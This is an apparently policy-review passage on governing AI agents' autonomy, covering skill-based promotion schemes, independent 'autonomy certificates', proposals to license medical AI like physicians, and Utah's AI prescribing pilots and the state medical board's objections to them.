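Weber and Taneja suggest promoting agents one skill at a time. An agent moves up if reviewers correct a smaller share of its outputs than they did three review periods earlier, the share is below a set limit, any automatic quality score is high enough and a person approves. If quality drops, the system demotes the agent automatically. Making demotion easier than promotion is sensible, but requiring improvement means that an agent that needed no corrections in either period could not move up. A mediocre agent whose quality never changed would meet the improvement requirement by chance almost half the time. Their published trial used 40 to 60 prompts per condition and an AI judge, and did not test whether agents did good work after promotion.

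Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", which an independent body would issue after running its own private tests. A certificate would cap how independently an agent may work, from level 1, where the user directs everything, to level 5, where the user can only watch or switch it off. It would apply to one combination of model, instructions, tools and setting, and the developer would have to renew it after changing any of them. The certificate would establish only that an agent works no more independently than its level allows. Showing that the level is safe for a particular job would require a separate argument.

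Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra ask in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025) whether medical AI should be licensed as doctors are. According to CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead*, developers would obtain a licence for the underlying model, which would have to meet minimum performance levels, and the licensing body would define what the model may do. A summary from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, adds that "digital boards" could put a system on probation, demand fixes or revoke its licence. Supervising clinicians and their institutions would be liable for restricted or higher-risk uses, and developers would become liable as their systems gained independence. That liability would give developers a financial reason not to seek more authority for their systems than their evidence supports.

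Penn LDI reports that Alon Bergman, Bob Wachter and Zeke Emanuel have since endorsed licensing, especially for systems that act without human supervision. But a licence for the underlying model seems too broad, because the same model can be harmless when it drafts letters and dangerous when it has access to a pharmacy, and new instructions can change how it behaves in either job. Certifying the complete agent, as Feng and colleagues suggest, fits the evidence better, although frequent updates could require a lot of retesting.

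Utah has gone ahead without a licensing system. The state's medical licensing board learned about the Doctronic pilot only after it had started, and in April 2026 it called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce's reply, *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), called each agreement a controlled test and noted that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. That is a good answer for the first phase but not for the later ones, when the system will issue prescriptions before any doctor has seen them. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) calls the state's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook". Utah has nevertheless kept expanding the programme. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that three pilots approved by October could eventually provide medication and care plans without human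 review.
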